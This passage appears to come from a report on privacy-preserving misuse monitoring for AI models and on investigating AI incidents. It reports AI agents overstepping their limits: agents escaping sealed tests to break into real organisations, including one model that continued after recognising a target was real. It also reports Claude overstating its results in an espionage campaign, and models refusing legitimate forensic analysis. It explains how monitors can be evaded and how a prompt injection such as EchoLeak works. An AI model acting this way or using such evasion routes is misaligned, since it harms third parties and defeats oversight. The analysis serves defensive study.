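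Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through the size of encrypted files or the timing of programs, and that outsiders can't verify that Google deletes uploads on schedule. Lagzdin and Ramage say the privacy guarantee protects each user, while Cheu and colleagues say it protects each upload. These are equivalent only if each user contributes one upload to a count. Tandon (2026) reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that each run is limited to about 100,000 inputs. A day's traffic at the invented service would therefore take about 100 runs.

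When counting misuse, it matters a great deal whether the analyst lists the categories beforehand. Google's system can count listed categories or have the language model generate them. A generated name could itself reveal something about a person, so the system publishes it only if it applies to enough people. Tandon gives a recording about an encounter with aliens as an example of a category to withhold.

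Suppose the invented service's 100 misusers use ten different methods, with ten accounts for each. For each method it has listed, the provider gets a count of 10 with an error of 1.4. An unlisted method appears only if its noisy count passes a threshold, which is 14 by Liu and colleagues' formula with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million. An unlisted method with ten accounts would appear about once in 200 attempts, while one with 20 accounts would almost always appear. DP therefore works well for tracking known kinds of misuse, but badly for discovering new ones while they are still small.

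### SHIP

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to combine listed and discovered categories. Analysts first write down the questions they want to answer, such as which symptoms patients report and which tests doctors suggest for each symptom. A language model identifies what the system must record about each conversation, here symptoms and tests. It then builds categories and subcategories from the data, keeping only those that pass a noisy threshold. Another model, which is given the surviving categories but not the conversations, suggests what might be missing, so a rare category can be listed even if too few people share it to pass the threshold.

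SHIP takes noisy measurements of how often categories occur together and uses them to generate a table of synthetic records with about the same pattern. It publishes this table instead of the real classifications. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget.

Chen and colleagues tested SHIP by having an AI agent answer questions from the published output alone. On a public set of chatbot conversations, the agent's accuracy on questions with definite answers was on average 12.7 percentage points higher with SHIP than with the best competing method. SHIP still had trouble with questions about conversations that change subject many times.

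A provider could use such a table to see which tools appear alongside which kinds of misuse, without learning who was involved. Separate totals can't show that. But SHIP divides its privacy budget among everything it records and every level of subcategory, so each question the analysts add increases the noise. With only 100 misusers, a detailed breakdown would soon be mostly noise.

### Reading before deleting

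These systems need a model to read every conversation they count, so none of them works on a log that never had any content. They differ in how long the provider has to keep data afterwards.

Counting requests in fixed categories requires storing the least data. Under ZDR, a classifier could label each request alongside the usual misuse check, and the provider could store just the label until the next count. Grouping similar conversations requires storing more, because a program needs many conversations to compare. Clio and Urania therefore need at least summaries or embeddings from the whole period, with the privacy risks described earlier. Anthropic excludes organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio, so its results don't cover how those customers use Claude.

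The provider also has to choose which kinds of misuse to count before it deletes the text. If someone reports a new kind of fraud, the provider can start counting it then but can't count earlier cases, as with a new jailbreak.

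## Keeping the content where the provider's staff cannot read it

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built a compromise between storing prompts and answers and deleting them immediately. The text remains for a while and a program may search it, but a person can normally read it only if someone outside the provider, usually the customer, consents.

### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days for two models. Claude Mythos 5 was open only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. The rule also applied on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although on Amazon's and Google's the text stayed with the cloud company. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models by opening a separate workspace for the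 new ones. Anthropic said it was being deliberately conservative with models this capable because classifiers can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August. It said that some recent models had been offered only on condition that the provider could keep sensitive content, and that it had designed PSP so it could continue to offer zero data retention. PSP would look for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's employees access to the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check this, because OpenAI had deferred the technical details to a white paper due in September.

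Anthropic changed course 13 days later, on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored text into the customer's own cloud account. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to businesses that found the best models hard to use with sensitive information. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers and spoken with every US bank considered systemically important worldwide. Anthropic said these companies mostly understood the reason for monitoring, and many already monitor their own staff, but they objected to an outsider reading what the monitor flagged. Having another company store their data would also have required them to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts.

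While they waited for EFS, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that effective detection needs stored text, because for nearly twelve weeks approved companies could run some of the strongest models available without the monitoring it had called necessary. Anthropic can withdraw the concession in response to misuse, but only if it detects the misuse. Perhaps it judged that a vetted bank was unlikely to plan a cyberattack. That is a reasonable view of the bank itself, but a thief could still use a bank employee's login, which is one of Anthropic's own reasons for monitoring.

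Both systems have since reached customers. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for buyers, says OpenAI's rollout began on 22 September. The promised white paper is also out, and OpenAI's current documentation cites one of its appendices. Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Expands Availability of AI Safety Monitoring With Zero Data Retention* (2026).

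The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists it as the default for the whole Mythos and Fable series, including Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. PSP is available only to eligible API and enterprise customers, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that ChatGPT's consumer plans don't include ZDR.

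### One suspicious sequence, four arrangements

Suppose the employee works for a bank. On 1 December they ask which machines run the old file-transfer program, on 8 December how to log in to those three machines remotely, and on 15 December which actions the bank's security software would report. No single request scores high enough to be flagged.

Under Anthropic's default rule, all three conversations are still stored on 15 December. Automated classifiers compare them and flag them, and one of Anthropic's approved reviewers reads the text. If the employee had pasted in a maintenance ticket, the reviewer can see it and drop the matter. The decision is well informed, but someone outside the bank has read a list of its vulnerable machines to make it.

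With EFS, the conversations go to storage in the bank's own cloud account, encrypted with the bank's key. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. An automated monitor reads a rolling window of the bank's traffic, finds the pattern and creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can fetch the case from storage or have it delivered to the system that collects its other alerts. An analyst then looks up the three conversations and can ask the employee about them in person, which no outside reviewer could do.

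OpenAI's ZDR with PSP also keeps the text in storage that the bank controls and has an automated system search it. The bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity, such as "cyber, high", and can use them to decide whether to act against the bank's account. If the bank disagrees with OpenAI's decision, it can appeal and share as much of the text as it likes.

OpenAI also reserves the right to move a customer, after written notice, to Private Retention, in which the encrypted text stays on OpenAI's own servers. For at least one of its services, OpenAI says that under this policy it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. That could be a serious gap in this case, because nothing had flagged the first two requests when they arrived. If OpenAI kept one unflagged request in ten, there would be only a 1% chance that both were still there on 15 December.

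| | Anthropic's 30-day default | EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Anthropic's servers, or the cloud company's | customer's cloud storage | customer's storage | OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the key | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can add their own | customer | customer | customer, in the August preview |
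| What reads the text | automated classifiers, then approved reviewers | automated monitor | automated monitor | automated monitor |
| What the provider's staff see | flagged text | no text | category and severity | category and severity |
| Who reviews a flag | Anthropic | customer | customer | customer, from its own records |
| Who can contest a flag | the customer, before reviewers who have the text | the employee, before the employer | the customer, by sharing text | the customer, by sharing text |

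None of these arrangements lets the employee appeal to the provider. If the bank wrongly accuses an employee, that employee depends on the bank to look up the conversations fairly.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, the analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to investigate and the provider to get an alert. Eight days later, Anthropic also moved investigations to the customer. The main remaining difference is the alert. OpenAI gets one and can act on it. When Anthropic announced EFS, it said that flags go directly to the customer but didn't say whether its own staff get a copy. Whether anyone besides the bank knew about the case would matter a great deal if the three machines belonged to a hospital and the bank ignored it.

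EFS may also have trouble with campaigns that span more than one company's platform. Anthropic runs the monitor on its own platform, but Amazon runs it on Bedrock and Google runs it on its cloud, and all the data stays within the cloud company's environment. If a thief stole one login from a bank that uses Claude through Amazon and another from a bank that uses it through Google, each monitor would have data on only half the campaign, unless the operators exchanged some kind of signal. Pogorelec mentions a recent operation in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents, kept stolen credentials between sessions, and targeted about 50 organisations. Dividing work like that between two clouds would take little extra effort.

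### What customers pay

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the text. For ordinary chat, this charge is small. Suppose the bank has 1,000 of the invented service's accounts and sends 10,000 requests a day, each as long as the sample request. Thirty days of text is about 1.6 gigabytes, which costs 4 cents a month to store at around 2.3 cents per gigabyte. Writing each request as a separate file adds about $1.50, and if a monitor outside the cloud read all 30 days of text once a day, transfer would add about $4. Agents that work through long documents might push the total to $60 or $70.

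Lost features are probably a bigger drawback. OpenAI lists its endpoints for hosted agents, saved conversations and uploaded files as ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR), because they have to store content to work. A bank that wants an agent with a memory must therefore build the memory in its own systems. ZDR also doesn't cover text that an agent sends to another company's tool, where that company's retention policy applies.

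The customer also needs people to review the cases. In the invented service, the five-flag rule would produce cases from about 102 accounts every 20 days. Spread evenly over 1,000 customers, that is one case per customer every six or seven months. An analyst could read all 200 of the account's requests in less than half a day. Real monitors will probably send more doubtful cases, but the work is still light. However, a team with two cases a year gets very little practice.

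### What it means to hold the key

For automated monitoring to work, software must be able to read the text without asking the customer, even when the customer holds the encryption key. Customers who hold the key sometimes don't realize this.

OpenAI already offers customer-held keys through a separate product, Enterprise Key Management, which uses envelope encryption. OpenAI generates a data key, encrypts the content with it, and sends the data key to a key service in the customer's cloud account. That service encrypts the data key with the customer's master key and returns it, and OpenAI stores the encrypted data key next to the content. To read the content later, OpenAI's software needs the customer's key service to decrypt the data key. The master key stays outside OpenAI's systems, so a thief who copied OpenAI's disks could not read the content.

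OpenAI's software has standing permission to request decryption. A monitor that compares thousands of conversations a day can't wait for someone at the bank to approve each one, so the bank consents once, during setup, and its key service then approves each request automatically. The bank can withdraw permission at any time, and its key service can log each request. But the bank can't see what happens to the text in the provider's memory after decryption, and in principle an administrator with access to that server could copy it.

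### Protected hardware

Confidential computing is meant to let a program work on readable text while the operating system and the people who administer the server can access only encrypted data. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Some graphics processors can do this too, which matters because AI models and large monitoring programs run on them.

Attestation is meant to let a remote customer check that the server works like this. It is a signed statement from the chip about the software it has loaded. The bank could set its key service to release nothing until it receives one.

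1. The key service sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip computes a hash of the program in protected memory. It signs the hash together with the random number and a new public key, whose private half stays in protected memory. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
3. The key service checks the signature. It also checks the random number, which rules out a recording of an older statement, and compares the hash with a list of programs that the bank accepts.
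4. If everything matches, it encrypts the data key with the new public key, so that only the program in protected memory can open it.

The bank now allows only version 7 of one monitor to decrypt its text, rather than the provider as a whole. Amazon's and Microsoft's key services already support this kind of condition. OpenAI's August preview and Anthropic's September announcement didn't mention protected hardware, so a customer should ask whether either company uses it.

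This protection slows the model only slightly. In 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 chips, the slowdown was less than about 7% for typical language-model requests, mostly from encrypting data on its way to and from the graphics processor.

The hardware is vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could spy on its memory traffic, extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected modes, and forge attestations. Few thieves could get that close to a server in a guarded data centre, but the company that owns the data centre could, and it is often the company the customer wants protection from. Running the monitor on a separate cloud company's machines helps, because a dishonest provider would then need that company's cooperation.

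### The provider still writes the software

Attestation proves that the provider is running the program it named, but doesn't show what that program does. If the bank accepts a hash of code that nobody outside the provider has examined, the program could be copying every tenth prompt into its alerts without the bank knowing.

Providers have a fair reason not to publish a monitor in full, since attackers would practise against it, but they could publish part of it. For example, the secret classifier could run inside a small, public program that controls everything leaving the protected memory and releases only one of ten categories and one of four severity levels per alert. Each alert would then have 40 possible values and carry at most about 5.3 bits of information. Even if someone had deliberately built the classifier to leak, a hundred alerts could reveal only about 66 characters of text,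 plus whatever it could encode in their timing. An alert with a free-text description would have no such limit. The narrow signal that OpenAI describes is therefore a real protection, provided that the limit is enforced and not just promised.

Updates make this harder. A monitor that the provider retrains every week has 52 hashes a year. If the bank's staff examine each version, they will delay urgent fixes, perhaps for a jailbreak that attackers are already using. If the bank accepts anything the provider signs, it is trusting the provider again. In the abstract of a talk, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of these designs (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). Gogia similarly thinks the approach is feasible and that verifying it is the difficult part.

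### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders check its software. Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for its servers and records each version in a public, tamper-evident log of the kind described earlier. The phone sends requests only to servers running a logged version, and encrypts them so that only those servers can read them. This prevents Apple from quietly using a special version for one user. Apple also offers up to $1 million to researchers who find serious flaws.

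To achieve this, Apple's engineers gave up general logs and the ability to log in remotely to investigate a faulty server. Most companies allow such logins, and their servers often log whatever seems useful, including pieces of users' data. On Apple's servers, only fields that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine.

A misuse monitor could follow the same rule, with the account, category, severity and version number as its only permitted fields. Its engineers would then have to debug it using only artificial examples and whatever customers chose to send, as they already do with classifiers under zero data retention (ZDR).

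Apple's system doesn't show how to detect misuse over time. Its servers keep nothing from a request after answering it. Another company relays the requests so that Apple doesn't see the phone's network address, and the requests don't identify the user. Apple therefore can't connect the bank employee's three questions. This protects privacy very well, but it removes even the metadata that other providers use to link requests.

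Protected hardware can retain some information. Google plans to let its similar system, Private AI Compute, keep information for a user across devices, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google wants this for a better assistant, but a misuse monitor needs the same ability to retain private information from one session to the next.

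### Splitting the key for emergencies

In the arrangements described so far, the customer can always refuse to open the text. If a monitor reports that someone at the bank is preparing an attack on a hospital, and the bank doesn't answer its phone, it might be reasonable for somebody else to be able to open it.

Splitting a spare key among several holders is safer than giving it to one trusted organisation, which would become a new target for thieves and courts. A set number of holders must then cooperate to open the text, just as Apple's photo-scanning system needed a set number of vouchers. With a "3 of 5" split, for example, any three of the five holders can open it.

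The table shows the effect of splitting, assuming that each holder independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 1% chance of having its piece stolen.

| Pieces needed | Chance that an emergency request fails | Chance that thieves can read the text |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.00000001% |

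Requiring three of five holders is better than relying on a single holder on both counts. Assuming that the holders are independent is optimistic, because one court could order every holder in its country to hand over its piece, and one flaw in shared software could expose all the pieces. Choosing holders in different countries with different systems reduces these risks.

Whoever puts the pieces together could keep a copy of the whole key. Cryptographers avoid this by having each holder use its piece to do part of the decryption, so the complete key never exists in one place. Envelope encryption also lets the holders limit what they decrypt. If each account has its own data key, they can decrypt the suspect's 300 requests from the last 30 days and leave the bank's other 299,700 encrypted.

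The choice of holders is more political than technical. If the provider, the cloud company and an outside auditor can open the text together, the bank loses the veto that made it agree to the storage. If every combination has to include the bank, the scheme doesn't help when the bank refuses. A workable compromise might require the bank and any two others, or all four others without the bank. OpenAI and Anthropic offered nothing like this in their announcements, because they were trying to win back customers who wanted fewer people to have access.

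### When the customer is the suspect

A bank that receives a case about a stolen login has a strong reason to investigate, because it is the victim. But a fraud ring that has signed up as a customer would receive the case about its own activity. It would learn that the monitor had detected something, and perhaps what, and it would have the only copy of the evidence.

Providers can keep out some of these customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict ZDR to organisations they have approved, and a new company with a prepaid card would presumably not qualify. Checks on individual requests also continue whatever the customer does. OpenAI can also impose what it calls Safety Retention on a customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it, but it must notify the customer in writing beforehand.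 A fraud ring that received this notice would stop or move to another provider. OpenAI couldn't recover any earlier text, so it would have ended the misuse on its own service without learning much about it.

A customer could also quietly delete the 8 December conversation before the monitor compares it with the others. If the provider has stored a commitment to each request, as described earlier, it can tell that a request is missing or altered, but not what the request contained. The provider could require customers to use storage that blocks deletion for 30 days. It could also treat a missing record as grounds for suspending service, but storage can also fail by accident, and a bank won't rely on a model that becomes unavailable whenever the bank's storage fails.

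An insider is a smaller problem, unless they are on the security team. If the case arrives in the team's shared alert system, several people will normally see it, and the storage system's log would show who deleted a conversation. The bank could also send a copy of each case to its auditors. Banks already take such precautions against dishonest employees, which is a good argument for leaving review with large, regulated customers.

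The argument for keeping content from the provider's staff is weak for small customers. A clinic with 12 accounts has the same duty of confidentiality as a hospital group, but nobody whose job is to investigate alerts. At the invented service's rates, it would get one case in about 45 years, and whoever opened it would not know what to do. The clinic could pay an outside security firm, which would then be reading patients' conversations. It could also accept Anthropic's default and let Anthropic's reviewers handle the case, since customer storage and fully automated review are both optional. If the system reports only to the customer, someone who works alone would be the only reviewer of their own flag. Gogia describes ZDR as moving the burden of investigation without removing it, and that burden may be too much for a clinic even if a bank hardly notices it.

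### Private from whom?

The announcements describe privacy from the provider, but EFS can give employees less privacy overall. Under plain ZDR, if the bank didn't keep its own log, an employee's question about a pregnancy or a pay dispute was gone once the model had answered. EFS keeps the question in the employer's storage, and the employer decides who may read it. The Stack reports that customers can set their own retention policies for this data, so some employers may keep it much longer than Anthropic's 30 days.

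An employer may have a legitimate reason to keep work conversations, and many already do. But an employer that turns on EFS to use a better model also acquires a searchable archive of what its staff have asked. As the customer, it controls the access rules, and it could choose to let analysts open only the conversations named in a Safety Case.

Courts can reach the archive as well. In a lawsuit over a dismissal or a failed merger, the other side could ask for relevant conversations, and the bank would have to produce text that might not have existed under plain ZDR. A judge could also order the bank to stop deleting, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. Courts could also turn to the cloud company, because "the customer's own storage" usually means Amazon's or Google's disks, and customers often keep the key in the same company's key service. A customer can keep the key on its own equipment instead,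 but losing it would make the text permanently unreadable.

It is less clear what a court could demand from the provider. The provider's employees can't read the text, but its software can, so a court might order the provider to make its software copy certain conversations. In 2016 the FBI obtained a roughly similar order, requiring Apple to write software to help it get into a locked iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI found another way in before the courts settled the question. With attestation, a changed monitor would have a different hash, so the bank's key service would not release the key to it. The court would then have to order the bank to accept the new version, so the bank would at least know about the change and could object.

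## Investigating an incident from what remains

Someone investigating an AI incident has to work with whatever these arrangements have left behind. They usually have to answer eight questions, roughly in this order, because each answer narrows the search for the next.

1. Did it happen? A complaint or a flag may be mistaken.
2. Which accounts or agents were involved?
3. When did it start and stop?
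4. What did people ask the system to do?
5. What did the system do?
6. Why did it do that?
7. Who was harmed?
8. Who must be told?

In practice the order sometimes breaks down, since a reporting deadline can expire while most of the other questions are still open.

### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors are weaknesses in how developers trained or built the agent. Contextual factors are the circumstances it worked in, such as an unclear task or a web page containing hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

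They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public accounts whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures would probably need different repairs. An investigator would need the email, the assistant's output and the reasoning the model wrote before answering to tell them apart. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

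Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of useful information. By a rough count, a provider could keep ten of them without keeping any content. These ten include software versions, records of changes to the model, random seeds, tool manuals and error codes, and they are enough to investigate a faulty update that affected everyone. The other eight include prompts, web pages the agent read, its reasoning and its actions, which is nearly everything that would explain a single conversation.

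They advise keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if an investigation needs more time, and keeping logs longer where agents do riskier work, such as spending money. They accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under ZDR, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least make some incidents rarer.

Nobody has much practice at investigating AI incidents, even with full records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the task as reconstructing what happened in one event and why, and calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent".

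### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but doesn't give the evidence for that. The group had used an automated system built on Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, and banned accounts and notified victims as it went.

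For each question, the table gives an answer, the record that supports it, and whether investigators could still reach the answer under three arrangements. In the first, the provider keeps only metadata and flags. In the second, it also keeps commitments, which help only if somebody has a copy of the text and hands it over. In the third, the customer stores the text. A category label such as "cyber" doesn't count as knowing what someone asked. Anthropic had the text when it investigated, so the last three columns are inferences, as are the records marked "inferred".

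| Question | Finding | Record behind it | Metadata and flags only | Commitments added | Text with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | a group used Claude for break-ins | sustained activity, then the text (inferred) | partly | partly | partly |
| Which accounts? | several, banned as Anthropic found them | account and network data (inferred) | yes | yes | yes |
| When? | detected in mid-September; several operations a second at the peak | times and request counts | yes | yes | yes |
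| What was asked? | help with supposed security tests | prompts (inferred) | no | no | no |
| What did the system do? | 80% to 90% of the hands-on work; it also invented some results | tempo and volume for the share; answers and tool results for the inventions (inferred) | partly | partly | partly |
| Why? | a false cover story, and tasks that each looked legitimate | prompts from many sessions (inferred) | no | no | no |
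| Who was harmed? | about 30 targets, a handful of them successfully | tool inputs and results (inferred) | no | no | no |
| Who must be told? | the victims and the authorities | the same (inferred) | partly | partly | partly |

Anthropic based its estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. No person types several requests a second, so a log of metadata alone would have supported much the same conclusion. It would have been less help against a more patient group that kept to ten requests a day, as the misusers at the invented service do.

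Metadata showing much more input than output suggests that a model was processing material it was given, but not that the material was stolen. Anthropic takes the imbalance it saw as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people. But the sample event from Amazon described earlier, with 18,694 tokens in and 356 out, has a similar imbalance, and so would any request to summarise a long report. Anthropic knew the information was stolen because it could read it.

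The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. A real firm running automated tests would produce the same tempo and call the same tools, so the metadata alone could not show that this was a crime. The difference was that the targets hadn't agreed to be tested, and the simplest way to establish that is to ask one of them. But the targets' names were in the text, so with only metadata, Anthropic could have closed the accounts and told the authorities that something was wrong, but it would not have known whom to warn.

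A provider could recover part of this by also keeping the outside addresses in an agent's tool calls for flagged sessions. Keeping them for all traffic would be hard to justify, because they would amount to a browsing history of users who were never flagged.

Neither commitments nor customer storage would have helped here, because the spies were the customers and would have had the only copy of the text. Commitments might have been useful if the police had later seized the group's computers.

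Even a full transcript doesn't settle everything. Claude often overstated its results, and sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work. The transcript would therefore include successes that never happened, and an investigator who trusted it would overcount the victims. Someone has to check Claude's claims against the targets' own systems.

### What victims can find out for themselves

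In July 2026, the agents that had got out of OpenAI's cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company investigated without access to the agents' prompts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it could say only in general terms which internal datasets and how many of its services' credentials were in question, but it had a log of more than 17,000 events. It used AI tools to reconstruct the timeline from the log, work out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days.

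It still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion. It assumed that an attacker had either jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted one. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were trying to solve test exercises and had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. A victim's server log could hardly have shown that, because it records the commands an intruder ran, and those would look much the same whether the intruder wanted to sell the data or solve a test exercise.

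The most useful log may belong to someone other than the victim. In a later timeline, Hugging Face (2026) reported recovering about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from logs the agent left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

The two companies found out almost by chance that they were investigating the same event. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, after an alert on its internal systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had collected. It contacted Hugging Face again, which had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an intruder had taken them. One of OpenAI's server names and an account on an outside storage service also appeared in both investigations.

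This kind of matching doesn't need the text. A credential is usually a long random string, so nobody can work it out from its hash the way they could an email address. A provider under ZDR could have a program spot credentials in agents' traffic and store only their hashes. A victim could then hash its list of stolen credentials and ask each provider to look for matches. Neither company has proposed this. A match would only be a lead, because the victim's own engineers may have put the same credentials through an AI agent during ordinary work.

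Investigators who have the text may find that AI models refuse to analyse it. The first models Hugging Face tried refused to analyse the log because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone studying attack commands from someone planning to use them. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

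### Three break-ins during testing

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs, Claude had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an environment that should have been sealed off, and had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

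Each run was a game in which Claude had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Claude's prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

In four runs, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a harmful software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

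These were Anthropic's own tests, so no customer's privacy was involved. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which an honest customer ran the agents instead and kept a log of network connections. The last three columns are again inferences.

| Question | Finding | Record behind it | Metadata and flags only | Commitments added | Text with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Claude broke into real systems | transcripts | partly | partly | yes |
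| Which runs? | six, by three different models | transcripts | partly | partly | yes |
| When? | the earliest in April | run times (inferred) | yes | yes | yes |
| What was asked? | find hidden information in a simulation without internet access | Anthropic's standard prompt | partly | yes | yes |
| What did the system do? | took credentials, read a database, published a package, scanned 9,000 targets | tool calls and results (inferred) | partly | partly | yes |
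| Why? | a false belief that the targets were part of the test; one model continued after realising that they were real | the models' written reasoning | no | no | partly |
| Who was harmed? | three organisations; the package ran on 15 systems | transcripts and outside records (inferred) | partly | partly | yes |
| Who must be told? | the three organisations and the package registry | the same (inferred) | partly | partly | yes |

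A network log would have shown that supposedly isolated machines were connecting to the internet. It would also have listed the 9,000 addresses that Claude scanned, but it might not have shown which one Claude got into. Without that detail, the customer would have to choose between sending 9,000 warnings, nearly all of them unnecessary, and sending none.

Commitments would clearly help answer one question, namely which version of the prompt a particular run used. The prompt was a standard document that the organisation running the tests would keep anyway. If each log entry included a commitment to it, an investigator could prove this without needing anyone's private text. The same would apply to a hospital's standing instructions for its triage assistant.

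A model's reasons for acting are much harder to recover. Anthropic concluded that its older model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5, which published the package, considered early on that doing so would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation. The third model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. These details come from reasoning the models wrote as they worked. In the metadata, all three would look like an agent attacking a stranger's server, with a shorter session for the one that stopped.

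These distinctions matter because Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That conclusion is convenient for the company that trains the models, and outsiders can check it only by reading the transcripts. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review by METR with access to all of them, which would have been impossible if it had kept only flags.

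Storing the text with the customer might not preserve the model's reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues give as an example of something a developer may have and others lack. A customer can store only what the provider sends, so if the provider withholds the reasoning and doesn't keep it, nobody will have it.

### Finding what nobody looked for

Nobody had reported these break-ins. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It found all three incidents within about a day of starting to look, but only because it still had the old transcripts. The earliest incidents were in April. Even if one happened on 30 April, a transcript kept for 30 days would have been deleted by 30 May, nearly eight weeks before the search began.

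OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website followed the same course. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. A copy kept for 30 days would have been deleted more than three weeks before that date.

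Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that two more incidents OpenAI rated critical went undiscovered or undisclosed for months.

Investigators can search a log without content after an incident, but only if their new question concerns a field that somebody thought to record. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed "transcripts or network logs" more thoroughly. Either might have worked in its case, because any connection from a sealed environment is suspicious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test, by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A connection would have been normal in that test, so the same search of a network log would probably have found nothing odd.

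False alarms also become harder to rule out. Suppose Anthropic had searched its 141,006 runs with a check that, like the one at the invented service, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. It would have had about 141 false flags and at most six true ones. A few people with the transcripts could sort these out in a day or two, but without them Anthropic would have had no good way to tell which flags were true.

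If customers hold the text, the provider can send them the new search to run on their own storage. The search would cover only text that customers had not yet deleted, and it would miss any customer who didn't run it. A customer who found an embarrassing break-in might also not report it.

The Medicare case also shows that a provider can have all the evidence and still fail to notify the affected agency properly. OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, 29 days after documenting the breach. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its handling of the response.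 A named contact at the agency would probably have helped, while keeping more data would not have.

### The account OpenAI had already banned

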